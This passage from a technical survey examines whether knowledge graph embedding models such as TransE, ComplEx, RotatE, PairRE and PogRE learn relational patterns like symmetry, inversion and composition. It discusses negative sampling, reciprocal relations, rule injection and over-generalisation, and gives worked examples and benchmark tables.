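1. **Memorisation.** The query is a training fact with a symmetric relation.
2. **One direction unseen.** The query is the reverse of a training fact, where the training set lacks that reverse.
3. **Both directions unseen.** The query is a validation or test fact with a symmetric relation, or its reverse.
4. **Asymmetry.** The query is a reversed training fact whose relation is not symmetric, so the original head entity should rank low.

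Unlike FB15k-237, the second test requires predicting facts that follow from a training fact by symmetry alone. RotatE did very well on the first test but not on the second. The drop suggests that training did not give these relations the angles of 0° or 180° that guarantee symmetry, although Sun and colleagues found such angles for "similar to" in WN18. This may be partly due to the data, since more than half of the training triples with symmetric relations have no reverse.

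ComplEx came second to last on the original test set but first on the third test, where neither direction of a symmetric fact is in the training set. Ben Rim and colleagues recommend considering ComplEx when generalisation on symmetric relations matters. However, symmetry alone cannot produce a correct answer on the third test, so ComplEx must have used other information about the entities. Its first place therefore does not show that it had learned symmetry best.

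DistMult did worst, even though it treats every relation as symmetric. Under its formula, predicting the tail entity of a reversed training fact is the same as predicting the head entity of the original. Its low score on the second test therefore means that it had not fitted the training facts well when predicting head entities.

All six models appeared to pass the asymmetry test, even DistMult. The test is too easy for relations in which many head entities share a tail entity. For example, if a training fact states that a particular man's gender is male, the reversed query is (male, gender, ?), and DistMult gives high scores to thousands of men. The man from the training fact may rank far down the list, so DistMult passes even though its top answers are wrong. A stricter test would compare the scores of the two directions for the same pair of entities.

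### Reading rules out of a trained model

Scores on chosen facts show whether a model gets those facts right, but not what else it would predict. One way to find out is to inspect the relation vectors, as Sun and colleagues did with RotatE's angles. This works only if there is a known condition that the vectors must meet for the pattern to hold, and ConvE has none. Another way is to add the model's predicted facts to the graph and then search the enlarged graph for rules, which works with any scoring function.

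Jøsang and colleagues used the second method on TransE, DistMult and ComplEx, with a model that assigns random scores for comparison. Besides the six WN18RR relations, they used a Wikidata graph of about 250,000 facts with the relations father, mother, spouse, child, relative and sibling. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run AMIE on the original graph.
2. Select 1,000 entities and consider the possible triples between them.
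3. Add the triples that the model ranks first, or in the top four or top seven.
4. Run AMIE on the enlarged graph and compare the rules.

Combining four ways of selecting entities (by frequency or at random) with four models and three cutoffs gave 48 enlarged versions of each graph. The table counts each new rule once per model, even if several of that model's enlarged graphs contain it.

| Model | New rules, WN18RR | New rules, family graph |
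|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0 | 0 |
| TransE | 659 | 986 |
| DistMult | 5 | 90 |
| ComplEx | 7 | 43 |

The original graphs had 10 and 94 rules, and all three embedding models preserved nearly all of them. Most of TransE's new rules were bad. Their average confidence under the partial completeness assumption was about 0.1, compared with nearly 0.5 for those from DistMult and ComplEx. One of TransE's new rules implies that a person's spouse is that person's father.

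This rule follows from the learned vectors. As the exact-fit algebra predicts, TransE learned vectors close to zero for "sibling" and "spouse", almost the same vector for "father" and "mother", and the opposite vector for "child". In the first coordinate, "child" is 0.009, "father" and "mother" are both −0.010, and "sibling" and "spouse" are 0.000. Inspecting the vectors therefore complements rule mining by showing why the mined rules arise.

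The usual measures gave little indication of whether a model accepted false facts, because a model can rank the known answers near the top and still accept many false ones. On the family graph, TransE had an MRR of 0.93, against 0.98 for DistMult and 0.99 for ComplEx, and it had the best mean rank of the three. These scores are higher than on a standard test, probably because each answer competed with only about 1,000 candidates. Random scores gave a mean rank of about 499, roughly half the number of candidates.

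DistMult's symmetric scores led to a mined rule that someone's mother is also their child. TransE led to the same rule, so a mined rule alone doesn't always show the cause of an error.

The results depend on the choice of candidates. Choosing the most frequent entities produced 105 new rules in the family graph, not counting those found only with TransE, while random selection produced 36. However, the rules from frequent entities had lower confidence. Raising the rank cutoff added new rules but lost some of the original ones.

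*A Method for Assessing Inference Patterns Captured by Embedding Models in Knowledge Graphs* (Krishnan and Rivero, 2024) also assesses the patterns separately from overall accuracy. The researcher collects the facts that a model scores as plausible during link prediction queries and builds a new graph from them. The overlap between the patterns in this graph and those in the original measures how well the model has captured each one. Because the evaluation already runs these queries, the method doesn't need a separate search through all possible triples. The researcher should also check how many of the collected facts the mined rules reproduce, since rules that cover only a few of them describe the model poorly.

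All these methods can show that a model's output agrees with a rule, but the model may have reached that output some other way. Changing the facts in the rule body, as an attacker would, tests more directly whether a prediction depends on them.

### Can adding the rule's evidence improve a score?

The *Comprehensive Study* also tried adding rules to trained models without retraining them. If a rule leads to the queried fact, the method computes the model's score for the rule body and combines it with the score for the fact itself:

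s = s(fact) + λ(s(rule body) − s(fact))

For symmetry, the rule body is the reversed triple. If several rules apply, the method averages their contributions, weighted by confidence. λ is chosen separately for each pattern.

This is an unintended test of whether a model has captured a pattern. If a model gives a fact and its reverse the same score, the bracket is zero and the correction changes nothing. DistMult's MRR on symmetric relations stays at 0.264, while RotatE's rises from 0.277 to 0.293. On inversion, RotatE's MRR rises from 0.590 to 0.644. RotatE's two scores must therefore often differ, even though its formula allows them to be equal.

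The improvement is weaker evidence that the rules help. In one example from the study, the task is to predict a sport at the 1980 Summer Olympics, and the hidden answer is rowing. Rowing ranks fifth by RotatE's score, sixth by the score for the rule body, and second by the combined score. Artistic gymnastics ranks first by both separate scores but fourth by the combined score. No average of the two scores could put rowing ahead of artistic gymnastics, so the method must have subtracted one from the other. For symmetry, inversion and hierarchy, the study's candidate values of λ all either replace the original score or subtract one score from the other.

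Subtraction's gains on FB15k-237 may come partly from how Toutanova and Chen selected the test facts, which is unrelated to logic. The hidden answer is never an entity that the training set links directly to the entity in the query. Lowering the scores of linked entities therefore removes wrong answers, even if they are wrong only because of this selection.

### Overlapping patterns, popular entities and accidental rules

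A relation often follows from several kinds of rule. In FB15k-237, the *Comprehensive Study* found overlaps of up to 50–70% between some patterns, and nearly all the relations in other patterns also followed from three-step rules. A good score on "symmetric" facts can therefore come from composition, just as BoxE could predict "verb group" facts without composition. Removing facts that follow from more than one kind of rule would make the comparison clearer but leave fewer facts to compare.

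High scores also come from predicting popular answers. Safavi and Koutra built a baseline that learns no vectors. It ranks entities by how often they appear with the relation in the training set, in the position being predicted (head or tail), and removes answers that the training set already contains.

| Dataset | Frequency baseline, MRR | Best embedding, MRR |
|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 0.236 | 0.356 |
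| Middle CoDEx graph | 0.135 | 0.337 |

On FB15k-237, the best embedding improved on this baseline by less than five percentage points for nearly 40% of the test facts. For 15%, it matched the baseline or did worse. About 16% of the test facts have a relation in which one entity fills at least half of the head or tail positions, compared with 1.3% in CoDEx. In the "gender" relation, for example, 78% of the tail entities are "male". Another 12.7% of test queries involve relations with a fixed set of answers. Each travel destination in the climate relation, for instance, has the same 12 months as its tail entities, so if the training set contains 11 of them for a destination, the twelfth follows by elimination.

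Models also learn what type of entity a relation needs. When Ben Rim and colleagues counted any answer of the same type as the hidden entity as correct, all five models they could test reached an MRR of at least 0.6. Predicting that the answer is a person narrows the candidates without any rule about relations, but it does little to identify the right person, since people make up 34% of the entities in FB15k-237.

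Entity frequency affects the patterns differently. In the *Comprehensive Study*, results on inversion and hierarchy improved as entities became more frequent, as expected with more training data. Results on composition fell and then rose, while those on symmetry declined. The study suggests that a frequent entity takes part in many relations, which pull its vector away from the position a symmetric relation needs. Two patterns can therefore score differently because their facts involve entities of different frequency, even if the model has learned both equally well.

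Some of the rules may hold only by chance. Ben Rim and colleagues found ten symmetric relations in FB15k-237 by reading their names, while the *Comprehensive Study* found 26 by mining rules, so at least 16 of the mined relations are not on the first list. Requiring a confidence of 0.9 instead of 0.8 reduces the 26 to six. AMIE tries so many combinations of relations that some will reach any threshold by luck, especially since most composition patterns have only a few instances. A model that doesn't learn such a rule scores lower on that pattern, but it may do better on facts outside the benchmark.

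## Which training choices decide whether a pattern is learned?

Models that can represent a pattern sometimes learn it worse than models that supposedly cannot. Part of the reason is that the scoring function limits which vectors would work, but the training procedure determines which vectors the model learns. Training can make a large difference for TransE. In the search by Ali and colleagues, its best configuration reached a Hits@10 of 0.570 on WN18RR, compared with a published 0.501 for TransE and 0.601 for their best RotatE. Nearly every model they tried had a high Hits@10 on the symmetric relations of WN18RR, but this measure hides TransE's difficulty ranking the correct entity first. DistMult also did surprisingly well on FB15k-237, but only with one combination of loss and negatives.

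### Missing facts used as negatives

Negative triples can train a model against a pattern. In the family graph, (Mia, child of, Tom) is missing, but inversion implies it from (Tom, parent of, Mia). It is also one of the 12 possible negatives for (Mia, child of, Nora). With 12 negatives per training triple, training treats this true fact as false about once per pass through the graph.

Suppose ComplEx has learned the inversion exactly, so that (Tom, parent of, Mia) and (Mia, child of, Tom) have the same score s. The logistic loss for the known fact and the false negative together is:

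log(1 + e⁻ˢ) + log(1 + eˢ)

This loss is smallest at s = 0, where it is about 1.39 and both facts get a probability of 50%. If the two relation vectors stop being conjugates, the scores can differ, and scores of 4 and −4 reduce the loss to about 0.04. Training on this pair therefore pushes the vectors away from the rule, while training on the five pairs that the graph lists in both directions pushes them toward it. The outcome depends on how many facts are missing and how often they are sampled as negatives.

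A missing composed fact can be more likely than a missing reverse to be sampled as a negative. Each negative changes only one entity in a training triple. Three training triples can become (Rosa, grandparent of, Mia), by replacing Karl, Ida or Emil with Rosa. Sampling never produces (Tom, married to, Nora), because no "married to" triple in the graph has Tom as its head or Nora as its tail. Missing reverses are therefore never sampled as negatives when everyone has one partner, but they can be when a symmetric relation has several answers, as "shares border with" does.

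One remedy is to replace entities more often on the side with fewer correct answers. Bernoulli sampling, which Ali and colleagues describe, replaces the head with probability a/(a + b), where a is the average number of tails per head and b is the average number of heads per tail. For "grandparent of" in the family graph, a is 1 and b is 3, so the probability of replacing the head falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and Rosa comes up half as often.

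In a large graph, a random negative is less likely to be a missing fact. One made from an FB15k-237 triple has about a 1 in 29,000 chance of being any particular missing fact. Ali and colleagues found that the margin ranking loss, which only requires a true triple to score higher than its own negatives, did worst overall. Losses that treat every negative as false did better, probably because most negatives are false.

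Random negatives are too easy. *KBGAN* (2017) points out that a model can reject most of them by type alone, because only a place can answer a "located in" query. The model learns more from a negative such as (New Orleans, located in, Florida). Many training methods therefore favor hard negatives, which the current model scores highly. But a missing fact that follows from a learned pattern also scores highly, so it can be picked as a negative. *HaSa* (2023) found that hard sampling picked far more true triples missing from the training graph than random sampling did, on both WN18RR and FB15k-237.

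RotatE's training method, self-adversarial sampling, draws negatives at random but weights each one in proportion to e^(αf), where f is its current score and α is a setting. Suppose α is 1, nine negatives score −4, and the tenth, a true fact that the model has inferred, scores 0. The tenth then gets 86% of the total weight, compared with 10% under equal weighting. Training therefore counteracts the pattern more strongly as the model learns it better.

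### Comparing every entity

In 1-vs-all training, the model compares the correct answer to a training query with every other entity. Every pass therefore treats all true answers missing from the graph as wrong. Overall accuracy usually improves with this method, although it might be expected to make patterns harder to learn.

Charpenay and Schockaert trained all their models with 50 random negatives per triple, then looked at what 1-vs-all training would change. The table below gives the MRR. Its version of MuRE has a trained bias for each relation.

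| Model | Dataset | 50 negatives | 1-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | FB15k-237 | 0.199 | 0.35 |
| | WN18RR | 0.405 | 0.46 |
| MuRE | FB15k-237 | 0.295 | 0.32 |
| | WN18RR | 0.436 | 0.49 |

On FB15k-237, ComplEx performs far worse than MuRE when trained with 50 negatives, but better than MuRE with 1-vs-all training. Each model has the same scoring function under both methods, so the patterns it can represent don't change. Many comparisons use one training method for all models, and may mostly show which model that method suits.

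The improvement in ComplEx can't all come from the extra comparisons, though. Its 1-vs-all figures come from *Canonical Tensor Decomposition for Knowledge Base Completion* (Lacroix, Usunier and Obozinski, 2018), which also used a new regulariser and reciprocal relations. The MuRE figures are a cleaner test because Charpenay and Schockaert ran both versions with the other settings unchanged. MuRE gained 0.025 on FB15k-237 and 0.054 on WN18RR. They estimate that 1-vs-all training scores about 100 times as many triples on FB15k-237, so they did not use it throughout.

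### Reciprocal relations

A graph may record "parent of", "child of" or both, and the choice is arbitrary. Lacroix and colleagues reformulated the training task so that this choice makes no difference:

1. For every relation r, add a reciprocal relation r′ with its own parameters.
2. For every training triple (h, r, t), add the triple (t, r′, h).
3. Train the model only to predict tail entities.
4. To answer a query with the head missing, such as (?, parent of, Mia), ask for the tail of (Mia, parent of′, ?).

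With 1-vs-all training, a model typically learns only to predict tails, but it is tested on predicting heads as well. Reciprocal relations solve this by turning each head prediction into a tail prediction with the reversed relation. They also save time in networks such as ConvE, which can process one entity and one relation and then compare the result with every candidate tail at once. Without reciprocal relations, predicting a head would require running the network once for each candidate.

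CP gives each entity separate head and tail vectors, so a triple (x, r, y) trains only x's head vector and y's tail vector. Adding the reciprocal triple (y, r⁻¹, x) also trains y's head vector and x's tail vector. Using reciprocal relations and their own regulariser, Lacroix and colleagues beat the best published results of the time on several datasets with CP, and did better still with ComplEx.

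The drawback is that each fact now has two scores, which can disagree. In the earlier TransE example, Nora was at (1, 1), Mia at (−1, 0) and "parent of" was (−2, 0), which gave (Nora, parent of, Mia) a distance of 1. If training sets the reciprocal vector to (1, 0) instead of (2, 0), the reciprocal triple has a distance of about 1.41. With a cutoff of 1.2, the model would accept Mia as Nora's child but reject Nora as Mia's parent. r and r′ form an inversion pattern that the model has to learn like any other, although every training fact provides an example of it.

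Reciprocal relations also change how a model can learn symmetry. They add (Tom, married to′, Nora) to the family graph, so the pair now appears in the missing order too. For the two older couples, the graph contains the same pairs under "married to" and "married to′", so training tends to give both relations similar vectors. If the vectors become equal, (Tom, married to, Nora) scores as high as the added triple. This works with any scoring function, including ConvE's, for which no relation vector guarantees symmetry. Ali and colleagues found that ConvE's published code adds reciprocal triples, which the paper does not mention and which seem essential for reproducing its results. These triples may also help explain why ConvE does so well on symmetric relations such as "diplomatic relation".

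In Charpenay and Schockaert's main experiments, with 50 negatives, adding reciprocal relations raised MuRE's MRR from 0.436 to 0.469 on WN18RR and from 0.295 to 0.307 on FB15k-237. It also increased training time from 159 to 274 seconds on WN18RR and from 389 to 487 seconds on FB15k-237. Ali and colleagues found that reciprocal relations were crucial on FB15k-237 for models trained only to predict tails, but that such models were competitive without them on WN18RR. This may be because WN18RR has many symmetric facts, and a model that learns to predict the tails of a symmetric relation also learns to predict its heads.

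### How many coordinates?

With enough coordinates, a model can memorise the known facts without learning the pattern. By the bound for ComplEx, 7 × 8 = 56 coordinates are enough to mark each of the 392 possible triples in the family graph true or false in any combination. Such a model can fit the 27 known facts and score all three missing ones as false. With two coordinates, ComplEx has only 60 real numbers for the whole graph, so it has to share them between facts, and treating (Tom, married to, Nora) as an exception would probably make it fit other triples worse.

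Using too few coordinates also worsens performance, more for some models than others. Nayyeri and colleagues trained several models with only ten coordinates. Their own model, SpacEss, rotates the head and tail entities in opposite directions and adds a shift. The table compares the MRR at ten coordinates with results for longer vectors.

| Model | FB15k-237, 10 coordinates | FB15k-237, longer vectors | WN18RR, 10 coordinates | WN18RR, longer vectors |
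|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.159 | 0.294 | 0.093 | 0.226 |
| DistMult | 0.159 | 0.241 | 0.100 | 0.43 |
| ComplEx | 0.165 | 0.247 | 0.203 | 0.44 |
| RotatE | 0.132 | 0.338 | 0.323 | 0.476 |
| SpacEss | 0.183 | 0.337 | 0.393 | 0.457 |

On FB15k-237, RotatE falls from first place to last. Nayyeri and colleagues attribute such drops to RotatE having only two possible values per coordinate for a symmetric relation, while SpacEss has infinitely many. But RotatE stays well ahead of TransE, DistMult and ComplEx on WN18RR, which has a much larger share of symmetric facts, so something other than symmetry must be limiting it on FB15k-237.

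Long vectors are often unnecessary. Ali and colleagues changed the loss and compared every entity, and found a RotatE configuration with 64 complex coordinates that reached a Hits@10 of 0.583 on WN18RR. The original result was 0.571 with 500 coordinates. These overall scores show that short vectors can be accurate, but not that they make a model apply rules.

### The rank bottleneck

In very large graphs, the number of coordinates can limit even a powerful model. A model's scores form a table with a row for every query and a column for every candidate answer. If the model's last step is a dot product with d coordinates, this table has rank at most d, however complex the network that processes the query. Badreddine and colleagues call this a rank bottleneck. Besides their bound for producing every possible ranking, they prove one that depends on the graph. To rank all true answers above all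 false ones, a model needs at least s − 1 coordinates, where s is the graph's sign rank. The sign rank is the lowest rank of any table with positive scores for true triples and negative scores for false ones.

No efficient method for calculating the sign rank is known, but it has an upper limit. If the entities are placed along a line and the entity at position x has the vector (1, x, x², …), the query vector holds the coefficients of a polynomial, which can be positive at the correct answers and negative elsewhere. Each correct answer requires at most two changes of sign, which gives the earlier figure of 2c + 1 coordinates for c answers. In FB15k-237, one query has 4,364 correct answers, which gives 8,729 coordinates. In the 2026 version of their paper, Badreddine and colleagues reduce this to 1,185 by reordering the entities so that answers to the same query are close together and can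 share an interval where the polynomial is positive. These solutions may be very hard to find through training.

Their remedy is to average several probability distributions. A softmax turns a query's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The new output layer, KGE-MoS, transforms the query vector **q** in K different ways and mixes the results:

P(t | h, r) = Σₖ πₖ(**q**) · softmaxₜ(fₖ(**q**) · **t**)

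The fₖ are small neural networks, and the weights πₖ depend on the query and add up to 1. In the earlier one-number example, with Nora at 1, Tom at 2 and Mia at 3, a single softmax always ranks Tom between the other two. Suppose the correct answers are Nora and Mia. With the query numbers 2 and −2, the two distributions over Nora, Tom and Mia are about (2%, 12%, 87%) and (87%, 12%, 2%). Their average is (44%, 12%, 44%), which correctly ranks Tom last.

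Mixing doesn't remove every restriction, because Tom still can't come first. In each softmax, Tom's probability is the geometric mean of Nora's and Mia's, so it never exceeds their ordinary average. After mixing, his probability still can't exceed the average of theirs.

The next table shows the average change in MRR from the new layer with K = 4. The last three datasets are biomedical graphs.

| Dataset | Entities | Coordinates known to suffice | Change, 200 coordinates | Change, 1,000 coordinates |
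|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 1,185 | +0.006 | +0.002 |
| Hetionet | 45,158 | 7,105 | +0.022 | +0.035 |
| ogbl-biokg | 93,773 | 6,051 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| openbiolink | 180,992 | 8,471 | +0.015 | +0.021 |

As the theory predicts, the gains are larger on the larger and denser graphs. On FB15k-237, the average change isn't statistically significant, and some models got worse, which Badreddine and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Mixing accounts for only part of the gain. With 1,000 coordinates on ogbl-biokg, DistMult's MRR rose from 0.801 to 0.821 with the extra network alone (K = 1) and to 0.837 with four softmaxes. A training step took between 1.7 and 2.8 times as long.

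With the new layer, some patterns also no longer follow from the form of the scoring function. Once a neural network transforms the product of the head and relation vectors, DistMult no longer scores both directions of a triple equally, so it has to learn symmetry from the data.

### Building rules into training

If a rule is already known, one can add the facts it implies to the training data. In the family graph, the grandparent rule gives (Rosa, grandparent of, Mia). Training on this triple raises its score directly, and a program that checks its negatives against the graph will no longer use it as a negative. *A Hybrid Model for Learning Embeddings and Logical Rules Simultaneously* (2020) adds newly inferred triples in this way in each round of training. TransE and ComplEx improved markedly, although according to the paper they cannot model symmetry and composition in the data. The paper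 suggests better negatives as a possible explanation. A simpler one is that the model can memorise an added fact without having to infer it.

Another method is to penalise relation vectors that break the rule. For inversion in ComplEx, the condition is **r₂** = **r̄₁**. If p and q are the real and imaginary parts of each coordinate and λ is the rule's confidence, a suitable penalty is:

λ Σₖ [(p₂ₖ − p₁ₖ)² + (q₂ₖ + q₁ₖ)²]

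It is zero when the real parts are equal and the imaginary parts opposite. Ma, Colas and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Rule Injection for Complex Embeddings*, give a corresponding formula for composition. Their model, InjEx, keeps the real and imaginary parts of every entity coordinate between 0 and 1. Relation coordinates also have non-negative parts and a length of at most 1. The penalty for "r₁ then r₂ implies r₃" is:

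λ Σₖ max(0, Re(r₁ₖr₂ₖ) − Re(r₃ₖ)) + λ Σₖ (Im(r₁ₖr₂ₖ) − Im(r₃ₖ))²

The real part of r₃ only has to be at least as large as that of the product, so r₃ can also cover facts that don't come from the chain. Because both penalties involve only relation vectors, the computation they require doesn't grow with the number of entities.

The composition formula does not guarantee that a model will infer a rule's conclusion from its body. For example, let all three relations be (1, 1), with **x** = (1, 0), **y** = (1, 1) and **z** = (0, 1). The penalty is zero and both triples in the rule body score 1, but the conclusion scores 0. The proof by Ma and colleagues compares the scores coordinate by coordinate, but here the two body triples get their scores from different coordinates.

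The conditions can also impose symmetry on relations that aren't symmetric. If r₁ and r₂ are symmetric and therefore real, their product is real, so r₃ must be real and symmetric too, as in the eBay example. InjEx allows no negative imaginary parts, so two relations can be exact conjugates only if both are real. InjEx therefore can't use the inversion formula for a pair such as "parent of" and "child of".

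InjEx still improves on ComplEx in practice. Ma and colleagues used mined rules with confidence above 0.5 and compared InjEx's MRR with published ComplEx results.

| Model | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.370 | 0.48 | 0.580 |
| InjEx, hierarchy rules | 0.390 | 0.482 | 0.632 |
| InjEx, composition rules | 0.408 | 0.481 | 0.610 |
| InjEx, both | 0.420 | 0.483 | 0.660 |

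WN18RR supplied only 20 rules, so the small change there is unsurprising. The restrictions on the vectors may account for some of the larger gains, since the table doesn't include an InjEx model with those restrictions but no rules.

In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues better isolated the effect of the rules by removing every training triple for eight relations of FB15k-237. Without rules, ComplEx had an MRR of 0.001 on these relations, compared with 0.123 with composition rules and 0.07 with hierarchy rules. When each relation had five training triples, composition rules raised the MRR from 0.162 to 0.207.

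Where examples are plentiful, penalties for breaking a rule seem to add little. Nayyeri and colleagues penalised violations of symmetry, inversion, hierarchy and equivalence (two relations holding for exactly the same pairs) in SpacEss. With all the rules together, the MRR rose from 0.760 to 0.789 on FB15k but fell slightly, from 0.337 to 0.335, on FB15k-237. During training on FB15k, violations of symmetry died away even without a penalty, so the data alone had taught the model that pattern, but violations of equivalence died away only when they were penalised.

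## Why do embeddings apply a pattern where it does not hold?

An embedding recovers missing facts by extending a pattern from known cases to new ones, and it may extend a pattern that holds only in some cases just as readily. Kim and Kim call this over-generalisation. They distinguish universal patterns, which hold wherever the rule body does, from local patterns, which hold only for some entities. One of their local patterns comes from the film data in FB15k-237:

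written by(X, Y) ∧ acted in(Y, Z) ⇒ has prequel(X, Z)

The rule holds when an actor writes the sequel to a film they appeared in. But most actors who write also appear in unrelated films. In FB15k-237, 74 chains satisfy the rule body, and the graph contains the conclusion for only 13 of them.

### How one instance can fix a rule

Kim and Kim trace the problem to the conditions for patterns, which involve only relation parameters. They derive the condition for composition in PairRE, which gives each relation two vectors, **rᴴ** for scaling the head entity and **rᵀ** for scaling the tail entity:

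f(h, r, t) = −‖**h** ∘ **rᴴ** − **t** ∘ **rᵀ**‖

Suppose a film x has a writer y who acted in z, the prequel of x. If all three triples fit exactly, then in every coordinate:

x r₁ᴴ = y r₁ᵀ, y r₂ᴴ = z r₂ᵀ and x r₃ᴴ = z r₃ᵀ

The first two equations give x r₁ᴴ r₂ᴴ = z r₁ᵀ r₂ᵀ. Multiplying both sides by r₃ᵀ, replacing z r₃ᵀ with x r₃ᴴ and cancelling x (if it is not zero) leaves:

r₁ᴴ r₂ᴴ r₃ᵀ = r₁ᵀ r₂ᵀ r₃ᴴ

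This condition contains no entities. If no tail weight is zero, each relation multiplies the head entity's coordinate by the ratio q = rᴴ/rᵀ, and the condition becomes q₃ = q₁q₂. For example, if "written by" multiplies by 2 and "acted in" by 3, the one known instance forces "has prequel" to multiply by 6. Any other film at x then has its writer at 2x and the writer's other film at 6x, which is where the model places the prequel. The model therefore predicts all 74 conclusions.

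In RotatE, too, one exact instance of composition makes the pattern apply everywhere, because it fixes each angle of the third relation as the sum of the other two. In PairRE, one pair of entities linked in both directions makes the whole relation symmetric, because it forces every q to be 1 or −1. DistMult's formula makes every relation symmetric, even without such a pair. Chao and colleagues, who introduced PairRE, presented its conditions as proof that the model can encode patterns, and Kim and Kim use the same equations to show that it cannot limit a pattern to the cases where it holds.

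They make the same criticism of CompoundE, which Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023) built from shifts, rotations and scalings in *Compounding Geometric Operations for Knowledge Graph Completion*. If **M** transforms the head entity and **M̂** the tail entity, an exact fit means **Mh** = **M̂t**. When **M̂** has an inverse, the relation acts as a single matrix **A** = **M̂**⁻¹**M**. Composition requires **A₃** = **A₂A₁**, inversion requires **A₂A₁** to change nothing, and symmetry requires applying **A** twice to change nothing.

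These conditions also do not involve the entities, but one instance is not enough to make the conditions hold. CompoundE divides each vector into pairs of coordinates and transforms each pair as a point in a plane. A rotation around one point leaves that point in place and moves all the others, so **A₃** and **A₂A₁** can agree on one entity and differ elsewhere. If they agree on three points that are not on one line, they are equal. The difference from PairRE is small, since three instances are still very weak evidence for a rule.

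### How many patterns have little support?

Kim and Kim counted a combination of three relations as a pattern if it had at least one composition instance. The table gives the number of patterns by instance count.

| Instances | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1,546 | 56 |
| 2–10 | 14 | 2,288 | 112 |
| 11–100 | 4 | 1,439 | 91 |
| 101–1,000 | 0 | 489 | 53 |
| More than 1,000 | 0 | 111 | 6 |
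| Share with ten or fewer | 88.6% | 65.3% | 52.8% |

About half of the inversion patterns also have ten or fewer instances, as do 20% to 42% of the symmetry patterns. Many of these patterns must be coincidences, but a coincidental pattern does little harm if its rule body rarely occurs. The dangerous patterns are those with few instances but many chains that satisfy the body.

### Does training fit facts that closely?

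The one-instance argument assumes exact equality, but common losses only push distances below a threshold or apart by a margin, as Nayyeri and colleagues objected in the case of symmetry. TransE shows how much this weakens the argument. For one instance of a composition pattern:

**r₁** + **r₂** − **r₃** = (**x** + **r₁** − **y**) + (**y** + **r₂** − **z**) − (**x** + **r₃** − **z**)

If the model accepts triples up to a distance γ, each bracket has length at most γ, so **r₃** can differ from **r₁** + **r₂** by up to 3γ. The conclusion of a new chain of two accepted triples can therefore be at a distance of up to 5γ, and the model may well reject it. One instance guarantees the conclusion for every such chain only if γ is zero.

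Relations with several answers, such as "acted in", also make an exact fit harder. PairRE can accommodate them by shrinking the tail weights, which lets a wider range of tail entities fall within the margin. But the proof that the condition implies the rule divides by r₁ᵀ r₂ᵀ, so it fails where either weight is zero. CompoundE has a similar gap. Ge and colleagues prove that a relation with several tails per head can fit exactly only if **M̂** has no inverse, but their condition for composition uses that inverse. In their trained model, most of the scaling values for "friend" were zero.

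Trained vectors come close to satisfying the conditions. Chao and colleagues found this for a composition in FB15k. Kim and Kim computed the difference between the two sides of PairRE's condition for two rare and two common patterns in FB15k-237, and in all four the values clustered around zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each side is a product of three weights, so when the weights are small, both sides and their difference are small too. Plotting the same difference for three unrelated relations would show how much of the clustering occurs without a pattern.

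Negative samples also counteract over-generalisation. Training can sample a writer's unrelated film as a false answer to a "has prequel" query and then increase its distance. The self-adversarial sampling of Sun and colleagues can hinder a model from inferring true facts missing from the graph, but it also helps suppress false conclusions drawn from a local pattern.

### Letting a pattern spread gradually

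Kim and Kim's remedy is to use relation matrices that mix coordinates. Suppose entities have two coordinates, and "written by" followed by "acted in" has the matrix **C**, while "has prequel" has the matrix **M₃**:

**C**(a, b) = (2a, b)

**M₃**(a, b) = (a + b, b)

For a film at (1, 1), both give (2, 1), so the rule holds. The difference between them is:

**E**(a, b) = **C**(a, b) − **M₃**(a, b) = (a − b, 0)

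The rule holds exactly only for films with a = b. For a film at (1, −1), the writer's other film is at (2, −1) and the expected prequel is at (0, −1), so the two points are 2 apart. For a film at (1, 0.9), which is close to the known case, they are only 0.1 apart. The model therefore extends the rule to similar films, but not to all films.

If a second instance starts from a film off the line a = b, then **E** must be zero there too. Every point in the plane is a combination of the two films' vectors, so **E** is zero everywhere and the pattern becomes universal. A diagonal **M₃** must equal **C** after just one instance, because it can send (1, 1) to (2, 1) only by doubling the first coordinate and keeping the second.

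The same reasoning gives the earlier figure of d independent starting entities for d coordinates, or d + 1 with shifts. Kim and Kim derive a matrix like **E** for a dozen kinds of pattern. For symmetry, this matrix is the difference between applying the relation twice and doing nothing.

A separate full matrix for every relation would be expensive, and it exhausted the memory of the graphics card that Kim and Kim used. Their model, PogRE, builds each matrix from two parts:

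**Lᵣ** = **QᵣR**

**R** is an upper-triangular matrix that all relations share. Each relation has its own **Qᵣ**, made up of k reflections, with k between 2 and 20. On FB15k-237, with 1,500 coordinates and 20 reflections, **R** and all the **Qᵣ** together take about 8.2 million parameters, compared with 533 million for a full matrix per relation. PogRE also keeps CompoundE's shifts, rotations and scalings, which it applies to the entities before **Lᵣ**. It rescales **R** so that the matrix cannot lengthen any vector, which helps the model treat similar entities similarly.

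Because the relations share **R**, a universal composition requires **Q₂RQ₁R** = **Q₃R** for the matrices **Lᵣ** alone, and so **Q₂RQ₁** = **Q₃** if **R** has an inverse. Products of reflections are orthogonal, so **R** must be orthogonal too. Since **R** is upper triangular, it is orthogonal only if it has 1 or −1 in each diagonal position and zeros elsewhere. With any other **R**, a composition can hold exactly throughout the space only if the shifts, rotations and scalings compensate. The theorem describes what follows from enough exact instances, but PogRE may be unable to fit that many.

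Kim and Kim also give a version for approximate fits. If the error is below ε for each of d independent entities, a new entity **e** = c₁**e₁** + … + c_d**e_d** has an error below (|c₁| + … + |c_d|)ε. The bound is useful only if the coefficients are small. If two films are at (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), a new film at (1, −1) has coefficients of 201 and −200, so the bound is 401ε. Random samples of PogRE's entity vectors were almost always independent, but independent vectors can still be as close together as those of the first two films.

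### Does PogRE over-generalise less?

Kim and Kim measure over-generalisation with a ratio. They collect the conclusions that local patterns imply, leave out those in the training set, and divide the mean distance of the true conclusions by that of the false ones. A ratio near 1 means that the model barely separates the two, and a lower ratio is better. The first column covers the prequel rule and one other film pattern, and the remaining columns cover all patterns in FB15k-237 up to a given number of instances.

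| Model | Two film patterns | 10 instances or fewer | 1,000 instances or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.927 | 0.851 | 0.795 |
| RotatE | 0.921 | 0.866 | 0.793 |
| PairRE | 0.917 | 0.749 | 0.651 |
| CompoundE | 0.910 | 0.744 | 0.638 |
| PogRE | 0.869 | 0.707 | 0.618 |

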